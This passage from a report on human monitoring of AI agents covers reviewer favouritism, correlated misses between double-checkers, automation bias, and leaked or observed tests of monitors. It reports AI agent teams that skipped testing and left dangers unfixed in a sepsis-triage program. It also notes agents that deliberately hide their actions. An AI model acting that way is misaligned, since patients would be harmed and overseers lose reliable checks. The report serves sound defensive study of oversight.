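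A 4% reduction is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Duflo and colleagues compared reports with the truth, while Short and colleagues compared familiar teams with unfamiliar ones, and both kinds of team may have missed a great deal. An average can also hide a rare but serious failure. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

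The obvious remedy is to rotate auditors, as Short and colleagues recommend. The NRC adopted a version of this after the first Peach Bottom case came to light. A draft memo filed with Stello's paper describes a new 1987 policy meant to limit inspectors based at a nuclear plant to five years at one site. Several inspectors strongly opposed it. One drawback of rotation is that new inspectors must learn the site, and the auditing managers whom Short and colleagues interviewed said that returning staff could finish faster.

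### Colleagues at an AI company

The evidence for these findings comes from prisons, factories and power plants, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Reviewers and researchers at an AI company are usually colleagues. They may eat together, own shares in the company and hope to work on each other's teams. When a reviewer stops a run, usually on uncertain evidence, a colleague loses time.

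Suppose reviewers stop the work behind the 50 most suspicious of the month's 1,009 alerts, and five turn out to be real. This would be an excellent result, since 10% of the alerts they acted on were real, compared with 0.9% of all alerts. But the other 45 stops would interrupt harmless work. If each lasted four hours, researchers would lose 180 hours of running time. If there are 15 research teams, each would have an average of three needless stops that month. They would remember those much better than the five incidents that the reviewers prevented, and some would probably ask for a phone call before the next stop.

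A researcher may sensibly ask a reviewer to call them about an alert, since they often know why an agent did something odd and a two-minute call could save four hours. The call becomes a favour when the reviewer stops checking the explanation, or gives friends a chance to explain that strangers don't get. The danger is greatest with ambiguous alerts. A friendly reviewer would still stop an agent that was plainly stealing files, but might accept "it always does that" about a strange change to a permissions file, even though an honest researcher could be wrong about what the agent was doing.

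Social pressure could have influenced the advice on 27 June 2026 not to stop OpenAI's evaluation, but the known facts fit an ordinary misjudgement equally well.

Human reviewers at an AI company should be less biased than Gujarat's auditors were, because they receive a salary whether or not a researcher likes them, and nobody can hire a more lenient reviewer for a single run. The company therefore should not expect changes like those in Gujarat to raise its hit rate from 35% to 86%. A weaker form of the problem may still exist if research managers influence reviewers' promotions or control the monitoring budget.

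Several of the Gujarat changes would be easy to copy. Software could assign alerts at random among qualified reviewers, so that researchers cannot choose a sympathetic one. Someone who does not run research projects could decide the monitoring team's budget and promotions. People outside the team could recheck a random 20% of closed alerts without seeing the first decision. That would be six alerts from each 30-alert shift, or about an hour of work if the second reading also takes ten minutes. Paying reviewers for accuracy is riskier, because a second opinion about an agent's log is far less certain than a second measurement of smoke.

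Random assignment has a drawback too, since a reviewer who knows a team's work will understand its alerts better. The company could have that reviewer explain the context and someone else make the decision. This takes more time, but the reviewer who depends on the team for answers no longer has to decide whether to stop its work.

The Gujarat readings also suggest a simple check. If reviewers give each alert a severity score and must stop the agent at 70 or above, the company could count the scores between 65 and 69. An unusual cluster there might mean that reviewers are marking cases down to avoid a confrontation, or it might have an innocent cause, such as a scoring guide that makes 65 a natural choice. Duflo and colleagues could rule out innocent explanations only because they had independent readings, so the company would need someone else to score a sample of the same alerts.

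With a fail-closed default, the software would pause the run, so the reviewer would no longer have to set back a colleague by stopping it. But the researcher will want it running again, and the reviewer could then do them a favour by restarting it quickly. The company should therefore log who asked for each restart, what explanation they gave and whether anyone checked it.

### Workarounds worth keeping

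Strict obedience to procedure would also cause problems. Sundaramurthy and colleagues saw that phishing campaigns, which use fraudulent messages to trick employees, changed their methods almost every week. Written procedures helped new analysts and kept teams coordinated, but became restrictive when experienced analysts could not question or depart from them. AI agents' behaviour may change just as fast. A reviewer who skips a useless step to spend longer on a suspicious log is doing what the company would want.

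Experienced inspectors also sometimes overlook small violations for good reasons. Short and colleagues cite research on government inspectors in which newcomers tended to report every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which were dangerous. Better judgement could therefore explain some of the slower growth in violations that long-serving auditors report. A company that treats every departure from the rules as misconduct will lose some of that judgement.

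A ban can also hide workarounds. If a company forbids reviewers to mute rules but leaves them with 600 useless alerts, many will close the alerts in bulk. The company then has the same gap in its monitoring, hidden by records that falsely show the alerts were reviewed. Managers would do better to ask why reviewers mute a rule, and to treat frequent muting as evidence that the rule needs fixing.

A practical arrangement would let any reviewer mute a rule openly for two weeks, with a written reason and an automatic end date. The software would keep recording the alerts, and someone would read a random 5% of them. In the earlier example, that means reading about 30 of the 601 alerts, which would take five hours instead of 100. The sample would show whether most of the alerts were still noise, but it would have only a 5% chance of including the single real alert, so it would not replace the rule.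 Engineers could use the two weeks to rewrite the rule. Muting a rule that detects tampering with the monitoring itself should probably require a second person's consent.

Shared logins are harder to defend, because the company can instead give analysts the access they need. Favours are harder still to defend, since they are often valuable partly because they are secret. When reviewers close an alert on a colleague's word, they could at least record that they did so and name the colleague. The company could then fully investigate some of those cases to find out how often the explanations were right.

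## Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A company that doubts the judgement of a single reviewer can have two people read each alert, and stop the agent if either thinks it is doing harm. The joint miss rate of 4% given earlier, for two people who each miss 20%, applies only if their misses are unrelated. In practice, when one person misses a case, the other is usually more likely to miss it too. The degree to which this happens is called dependence.

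The nuclear industry has a standard way to allow for it. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is a method for estimating how often plant staff will make mistakes. Let N be the second reviewer's miss rate when working alone. The chance that this person misses a case that a colleague has already missed is

a + (1 − a) × N,

where a runs from 0, for unrelated misses, to 1, when the second reviewer misses everything the first one did. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set out the values that THERP uses: 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The table applies them to two reviewers who each miss 20% alone.

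| Dependence | Chance of the second miss | When N is 20% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

With high dependence, the second reviewer reduces the miss rate by 8 percentage points, half the 16-point reduction from an independent one. Adding a third reviewer under the same conditions brings the joint miss rate down to 7.2%, which is still higher than the rate for two independent reviewers.

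Dependence between reviewers increases the share of harmful cases they both miss by a larger factor when each reviewer is good. Two independent people who each miss 1% of harmful cases would together miss one in 10,000. Even low dependence multiplies that rate by six, and high dependence multiplies it by about 50.

The three intermediate values are educated guesses. An early edition of the THERP handbook, published by the NRC, describes them as interim. A value of about a quarter was considered for low dependence but rejected because the results were too far from those for independent tasks. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the values for over four decades without a documented technical basis. Their own estimates, from student operators in a reactor simulator, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. However, each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which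 both actions failed, and the actions were successive steps by the same person. The table is therefore a guide to how much dependence could matter, and a company would need its own data to know which row applies.

### Where shared misses come from

The handbook describes complete independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual". It advises analysts to assume more dependence when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities. A second responder much like the first might therefore not have changed OpenAI's advice of 27 June 2026.

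One of the handbook's examples is a person checking their own tax return. If they add a column of figures the same way twice, they are likely to repeat a mistake, while adding it from the bottom up is more likely to reveal one. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, they will probably misread it the same way the next day. An unclear escalation policy could lead a whole team of reviewers to make the same misreading, and having more of them read each alert would not help.

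Reviewers may also rely on the same incomplete evidence. Suppose both read a software-generated summary of an agent's log, and the summary leaves out the decisive command in one harmful case out of ten. However careful they are, both will probably miss those cases, so their joint miss rate can't fall much below 10%.

Some cases are also harder than others for everybody. Suppose 80% of harmful cases are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each reviewer misses 80%. Each person's overall miss rate is still 20%. If the two never communicate and their misses are unrelated within each group, together they miss

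0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%.

This is slightly worse than THERP's figure for high dependence, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other. An AI agent that deliberately hides its actions would produce more of the hard cases. Giving one reviewer different evidence might solve this problem, but keeping the reviewers apart would not.

The remaining causes are social. A second reviewer who knows the first verdict may look for reasons to agree with it, or may not want to overrule a friend. Each reviewer may also work less hard because the other is there to catch mistakes. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, and when a colleague already does the task well.

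### Double-checks in hospitals

Children's hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of one such hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors.

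Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 3,296 (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. For example, a nurse might announce the dose and ask a colleague to confirm it. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

Required double-checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is still possible. With only 36 independent checks, the study provides almost no evidence about how well those work. It provides much better evidence that a rule requiring two people does not produce two separate judgements. The primed checks, which were not independent, averaged 6.4 minutes each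 and took about 350 hours in total.

Results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to do it for 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. They may have paid more attention because they had a reason to want a second opinion. But more careful nurses may also ask for a check more often, so the check itself may not be the reason for the lower odds.

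Westbrook also worked on an earlier systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues), which found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies it covered reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreeing that good studies are scarce but defending the judicious use of independent checks. That defence seems reasonable, since hardly anyone has tested independent checks. Watson and Sides write that people across high-hazard industries have confidence in two-person checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

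### Two inspectors in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of seeing the partner's answer. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find the letter E in 320 blurred images that imitated breast X-rays. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

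In the first experiment, with 60 participants, neither inspector saw the other's results, and nobody loafed. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71% between them. Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image in total (15.3 seconds, against 8.0 for one person) and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. Part of their advantage may come from the extra time, since Cymek did not rule this out by testing one person with twice as long.

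The published averages allow a rough estimate of dependence. First inspectors missed 50% of targets and second inspectors 54%, so both would have missed the same target 27% of the time if their misses were unrelated. The actual figure was 29%, which corresponds to a value for a of about 7%, close to THERP's low level. But the conditions strongly favoured independence, because the partners were strangers and their computers were not connected. Cymek combined their results afterwards.

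In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, and then the imaginary partner missed all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent less time per image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9). They found 34% of the nine targets, compared with 36% for people working alone and 44% for first inspectors, but these differences were not statistically significant. Second inspectors also raised the fewest false alarms.

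This result is some evidence against the view that seeing a colleague's verdict ruins a second check. But the experiment had only nine targets and about 19 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss. An earlier study by Cymek and Manzey, which Cymek summarises, did find one. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the verdicts of a very reliable first checker did much less checking themselves and missed more faults, while those who did not see the verdicts worked as hard as people working alone.

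The difference may be due to workload, though the studies differed in other ways too. A reviewer of AI agents who has twelve alerts waiting and a colleague on the phone is more like the busy participants in the earlier study. In both studies, pairs still found more than individuals did.

A second reviewer who watches at the same time as the first may add little checking. Cymek describes an experiment in which pairs monitored an automated chemical plant together. Each partner checked the automation less often than someone working alone, and the pair's combined checking was not significantly greater than one person's. Two reviewers watching the same live agents could rely on each other in a similar way.

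### When the first checker is software

Most human reviewers of AI agents are already second reviewers, because an automated monitor has checked the case before them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, therefore makes the person's verdict depend on the monitor's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes this bias from anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

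People who read only alerts never see the cases the monitor fails to flag, so for those cases they depend on it completely. Automation bias matters when somebody does see a case the monitor has got wrong. For example, an auditor may read a session that raised no alert, or a reviewer may receive a serious case with a low severity score and a reassuring explanation.

*Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested what happens when an apparently reliable machine misses something. In the study, 42 students looked for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had inspected the boards first. The robot appeared to find every defect in the first three blocks of images, then missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

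Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, and students working alone found 4.2. Their miss rates were 34% and 15%, so a is about 22%, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Because both groups searched for the same five defects, harder cases cannot explain the difference. If the machine also tends to miss the cases people find hardest, total dependence would be higher.

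The evidence is modest because the sample was small and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction. The students also saw a machine that was right for most of the session, whereas people who read security alerts mostly see false ones. These reviewers might learn to distrust the monitor's alerts but still trust it when it raises none, which would be particularly bad for an auditor.

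Both groups searched almost all of each board, took about the same time and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. In this experiment, review times would have given no warning of weaker oversight, although watching for a fall in them is one of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose.

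Another of their proposals addresses the cause more directly by having reviewers record their own view before the software shows its recommendation. A monitoring team could do this by hiding the severity score and explanation until the reviewer enters a provisional verdict. The reviewer would still know that the session had triggered an alert, unless the company mixed in some that hadn't. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so some reviewers would probably type a quick guess to reveal the recommendation.

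### Teams of AI agents

Like human reviewers, AI agents can leave problems for each other to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found this when it compared single agents with teams that used the same model. An AI still has some advantages as a second reviewer, because it does not get bored or worry about offending a friend, and software can easily hide another reviewer's verdict from it.

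In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, and each programmer had its own part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

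Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, 84% of the gap disappeared. This explanation fitted less well on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points.

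Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other's work, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it. Naming a lead without the specification helped more with some models than with others.

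These teams were writing software rather than reading alerts, and all the models came from Anthropic. The study also did not measure whether two AI reviewers miss the same cases. Two copies of one model could well miss many of the same cases, because they have had exactly the same training. A model from another developer would probably share fewer of the same weaknesses, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

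Human teams could easily copy the safety lead. For each alert, the software could name one person who has the authority to stop the agent and remains responsible until the case is closed. The second reviewer's job would then be to challenge that person's decision, and each would be less likely to assume that the other is handling the alert.

### The price of an independent check

A second review is blind if the reviewer does not know the first verdict, and separately informed if they use different evidence. For example, one reviewer might read the software's summary while the other reads the original log and asks the employee what the agent was supposed to do.

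In the earlier example of 1,009 alerts a month, a second ten-minute reading of each takes 168 hours, or about 1.2 more people. If the second reviewer needs half an hour to read the original log, that rises to 505 hours, or about 3.5 people. Limiting the half-hour reviews to the 100 most serious alerts would take 50 hours, but would depend on the automated monitor ranking alerts correctly.

Nine of the 1,009 alerts are real. A reviewer with a 20% miss rate would overlook 1.8 of them on average, and an independent colleague would catch 1.4 of those. At ten minutes per alert, the second review would take about 117 hours for each extra real alert caught. At high dependence, the colleague would catch only 0.7, and each would take 234 hours. Making the second check independent may therefore be a better use of money than adding a third reader.

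A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly escalates 10% of the false alerts and their errors are unrelated, escalating whenever either is worried produces 190 false escalations instead of 100. Escalating only when both are worried would reduce the number to 10, but two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of real alerts would both catch only 64% of them, fewer than one reviewer alone. It would be safer to pause the agent when either reviewer is worried and have a third person settle disagreements. That person would have about 183 disagreements to settle a month, which at 15 minutes each would take another 46 hours.

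A second review also adds delay, which matters when an agent is still running. If the second reviewer starts only after the first has finished, the agent has another ten minutes to act. The two reviewers can instead read the alert at the same time, but then both must be free when it arrives.

A company can save some work by sending only dismissed alerts for a second reading, since somebody is already acting on the escalated ones. The saving is small, because reviewers dismiss about 900 of the 1,009 alerts. This practice also reveals the first verdict, because the second reviewer will soon realise that a colleague judged every case in the queue harmless. Mixing in a few escalated alerts would make the second reviewer less sure of the first verdict.

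To find out whether the expense is worthwhile, the company could give both reviewers the same planted harmful cases and use the formula that Yang and Park derive from THERP:

a = (m − w × N) / (w × (1 − N)),

where w is the number of cases the first reviewer missed, m is the number both missed, and N is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently. If the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 cases, the second misses 12 of those 20, and N is 20%, then a is (12 − 4) / 16, or 50%. With so few shared misses, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about a quarter and three-quarters, so a small team would need to collect results over many months.

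## Why tests of human monitors overstate their performance

Planted cases measure performance well only if monitors handle them like any other alert. People who know they are being tested tend to do better than they do in routine work, so a company that relies on their test scores will overestimate how well its monitors perform.

### How a test differs from a shift

For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested 83 professional airport screeners on X-ray images of passengers' belongings. A quarter of the images contained a threat. The screeners took a ten-minute break after every 200 images and finished within an hour and a half. These conditions suited a study of what makes a threat hard to see, but the results would be a poor guide to how many bombs the same people would find on a normal working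 day.

Tests of people who monitor AI agents can differ from ordinary duty in similar ways:

| | In a typical test | On an ordinary shift |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Reviewers know an attack is coming | Reviewers expect another false alarm |
| Harmful cases | Often 10% to 50% of the total | 0.9% of alerts in the earlier example |
| Length | An hour or two | Eight hours, sometimes at night |
| People | Rested volunteers or the best staff | Whoever is on the rota |
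| Observation | Someone records every decision | Usually nobody is watching |
| Consequences | Stopping an agent annoys nobody | A colleague may lose hours of work |

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a test with a higher share of harmful cases than real work can greatly overstate performance for that reason alone. If the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 aimed to be right as often as possible, they would catch about 80% of harmful cases in a test where a quarter of the cases are harmful, but only 29% at work. Real reviewers probably adjust less to how common harmful cases are.

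A test can also make reviewers look worse than they are. Someone reading logs from an invented company can't use what they know about their colleagues' habits, and testers may choose unusually hard cases. But most of the differences in the table make reviewers look better than they are.

### Guards who had seen the attack plans

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defended it against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two of these, but they won all four, and the site manager became suspicious.

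The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before a live test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. Both denied that this had affected what they did, but inspectors who watched the same simulations noticed that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The inspectors concluded that the test results were unreliable. A live test at Y-12 cost between $50,000 and $85,000.

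The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, replaced less-prepared guards with better ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on stand-by. They said guards had also disabled the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, for example by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing Vaseline on the sensors. The inspectors believed these accounts but found no documents to support them. Two employees named by witnesses denied passing on secret information.

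The guard company, Wackenhut Services, helped plan the tests, supplied the defenders and received fees that depended on its performance. An AI company would create the same conflict of interest if the head of its monitoring team designed the test that determined the team's budget. The AI company should also write down the score it expects before the test. The site manager became suspicious of the guards' four wins because he could compare them with a prediction. Without one, he might have congratulated the guards.

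The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at Y-12, which happened in 2012 while inspectors were examining the site's guards after a security breach. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed a test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. It reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The email did not say to keep the test secret, but the document was headed "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading, which the inspector general did not believe, Oak Ridge Today reports. Officials had to postpone and rewrite the test.

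### An email to 388 airport security staff

In April 2006 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security began covert tests at 14 airports. On 28 April, when the inspector general still had 11 airports to test, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, sent about 388 of its staff an email headed "Notice of possible security test". The email said that the testers changed the date on a boarding pass, and it described a white woman whose identity card showed an Asian woman.

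A senior TSA official recalled the email within 14 minutes. *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2009) reports that it still reached at least 187 people, four of whom worked at airports due for a test. Several senior officials knew about the email, but none told the testers, who could have changed their methods or sent different people.

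TSA replied that airport police had spread the warning first and that the officer who sent the email was worried about impostors. The inspector general rejected this explanation because TSA had not reported any impostors to the FBI or to its own intelligence section. The recall also suggests that at least one official realised what the email had done.

Warning a colleague about a test takes very little effort, and the colleague will probably return the favour. The notice that TSA passed on ended with "We are getting the word out." According to News On 6's *Report supports charge that airport screeners were alerted to covert testers*, a private screening company at San Francisco airport followed testers on surveillance cameras between August 2003 and May 2004 and warned screeners before the testers arrived.

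Reviewers of AI agents share chat channels, so one message about a test could ruin it within minutes. Testers can look for leaks by comparing results over time. If reviewers miss three of the first 10 planted cases and none of the next 20, somebody may have warned them, or they may have learned from the first 10. Changing the type of case halfway through would help separate these explanations, because a warning about fake uploads would not help anyone recognise a fake change to access permissions.

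### What people do while someone is watching

People can also change their behaviour when they see an observer, even if they had no advance warning. US hospitals receive unannounced inspections every 18 to 36 months, and staff notice when the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Their data covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions.

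In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. Adjusting for differences between patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), which would mean about 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 percentage points.

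The researchers suspected that staff were more attentive but could not identify what had changed. Infection rates and other safety measures did not differ significantly. The effect also faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*. It was small, perhaps because most hospital deaths have little to do with how attentive staff are in a particular week.

Observation has a much larger effect on acts that people can easily do or skip. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, used open and secret observers at a hospital in Taiwan. The secret observers, mostly medical students, memorised a short code for each event and wrote it down later. Wu and colleagues compared 3,047 pairs of observations, matched by department, occupation, place and time of day. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions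 that required it when the observer was open, and on 55% when the observer was secret.

| Staff | Open observer | Secret observer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 points |
| Doctors | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
| All staff | 78% | 55% | 24 points |

Nurses did much better than doctors under open observation but slightly worse under secret observation. A company that tested its reviewers openly could therefore misjudge which of them do better, as well as their average performance, and might send the wrong people for extra training. The gap between open and secret results was widest on the late-night shift, at 45 points, but this figure comes from only 38 pairs and the differences between shifts were not statistically significant. Some of the overall gap may also be due to who was observing, since most of the open observers were nurses.

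Automatic counters avoid that problem. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, fitted a German intensive care unit with dispensers that recorded each use. Staff used them 3.9 times per patient per hour while a student openly observed, and 2.6 times at the same hours on other days. Use returned to its usual level as soon as the student left. The observed compliance rate was 70%. Rahe and colleagues reduce this by 24% to estimate a true rate of 53%, but use was a third lower without the observer, which would put the true rate nearer 47%. In earlier years, when a well-known hygiene specialist observed, the rate was between 80% and 85%, so the rate may also depend on who is observing.

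In a Brazilian intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* found a similar drop in compliance, from 65–71% with an observer in the room to 40% without one. But Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, found little difference in compliance in nine Iranian intensive care units, with 58% under open observation and 60% under secret observation. The staff may have been so used to observers that they no longer reacted, or may have recognised the secret ones.

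Being watched probably changes how people review an agent's log less than it changes hand-washing, but more than it changes hospital care as a whole. Reviewers who know they are being watched can easily choose to open the full log, so they might do it much more often, but they can't understand an unfamiliar command just by choosing to.

### Covert tests of guards at US federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service uses contract guards to screen visitors at about 2,500 US government buildings. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife past these guards in a bag. The guards found the item in 14 of 27 tests, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

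With only 27 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 71%. That range assumes GAO chose the buildings at random, which it did not. But the service's own covert tests gave a similar result. Guards missed the item in about half of the 488 tests with usable records from 2020 to 2023.

Over the same four years, guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. If they missed real items as often as planted ones, a similar number got through. Similarly, we can't tell from the number of agents an AI company's reviewers have stopped how many they missed. Neither set of tests measured how the same guards perform when they know about a test, so we can't calculate how much a warning would have improved their scores.

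The service also learned less from its tests than it could have. Staff recorded similar results as a pass in some cases and a failure in others, and gave "human factor" as the cause more than 80% of the time. Some of those records described faulty equipment, or guards who had found the item but not reported it. Guards who missed mock explosives sometimes received training on an unrelated subject. According to Government Executive (2025), the House of Representatives voted 402–0 in 2025 for a bill that would require a standard method for analysing the tests and corrective training for guards who fail.

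A covert test may reveal a weakness that has little to do with attention. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a knife into 30 medical facilities for veterans, and staff did not detect it in any of them. Twenty-eight of the facilities had no metal detector, and a guard can't see a knife inside a backpack. One of the other two had a detector that was not in use. At the other, the alarm sounded, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. More attentive staff could have prevented only this last failure. Similarly, if a reviewer misses a planted case because the log omits the decisive command, the log needs to be improved.

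### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Airports can run covert tests all day using threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately reveals whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake image.

The fakes also make threats less rare. At the European airport studied by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, the system's target was to put a fake in 2.9% of images. Screeners therefore had regular practice and feedback. Because they knew the software was always testing them, any extra care they took was part of their ordinary work and did not end when an inspector left.

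The score is the share of fakes that a screener detects. In this version of the system it says nothing about false alarms, so a manager can't tell a worse eye from a stricter threshold. It also varies by chance, since some fakes are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues measured how consistent the scores were, using about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years. Psychologists call this consistency reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

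k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the fakes were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 fakes by the formula, and 0.9 would take about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

These numbers would be hard to reach in AI monitoring. A reviewer who reads 120 alerts a week, 3% of them planted, would see 3.6 planted cases a week. If scoring log reviewers took as many cases as scoring X-ray readers, it would take about 28 weeks to reach a reliability of 0.7 and more than two years to reach 0.9, by which time many reviewers will have left. Planted cases are therefore better for judging a team than for deciding individual bonuses.

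Scores on the fakes also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests with real objects, which is good evidence that the fakes measure a useful skill. Earlier research found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners say they sometimes recognise a fake because it looks artificial. A bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, for example, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues found such flaws in about one image in six. Poor alignment made threats easier to detect, but impossible positions had no clear effect. The researchers estimated that removing the alignment flaws would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

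Fake agent logs could contain more obvious clues that they are fake, such as an employee who is not in the staff directory or a project that nobody has touched for a year. The company could check for such clues by asking two or three experienced former reviewers to sort planted cases from real ones. If they can pick out the planted cases much more often than chance, current reviewers probably can too.

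### Planting cases in a live queue

The most realistic way to test human monitors is to have an agent do something that looks harmful, using dummy data and working where it can do no damage. A small test team could start the agent from a real employee's account, with that person's consent. The automated monitor would score the session as usual, and the alert would join the ordinary queue. The employee has to be real because the reviewer may phone them, and an invented employee who never picked up would quickly give the test away. The employee also needs a prepared answer about what the agent was doing.

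Very few people should know about the test in advance. To avoid disrupting operations, the Homeland Security inspector general decided to keep telling the TSA director responsible for each airport before a test, but wanted TSA not to tell managers or supervisors. An AI company might tell one senior executive and one person on duty who can intervene if a reviewer is about to shut down an important service or call the police. The head of the monitoring team should find out only afterwards.

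Software should choose test times at random across every shift, including weekends and holidays. Nobody should postpone a test because the queue is long or somebody is ill, since attackers may exploit those conditions. After the complaints about extra guards at Y-12, Wackenhut began recording where guards were at a given moment and starting exercises from those positions. A monitoring company can do much the same by testing whoever is on duty, without changing the rota.

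The testers should record when the reviewer opened the alert, which evidence they read, what they decided and when the agent stopped. This would let the testers tell whether the reviewer did not recognise the harm, or recognised it but could not find anyone with the authority to act. It could also show whether the agent finished before anyone opened the alert.

Reviewers may start to assume that every alarming case is a test. This does little harm at first, because they should escalate either way. It becomes dangerous if the responders who receive the escalation relax too. Responders should treat each case as real until the test team ends it, and the test team should end it only after the responders have stopped the agent or clearly failed to.

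### How many planted cases are enough

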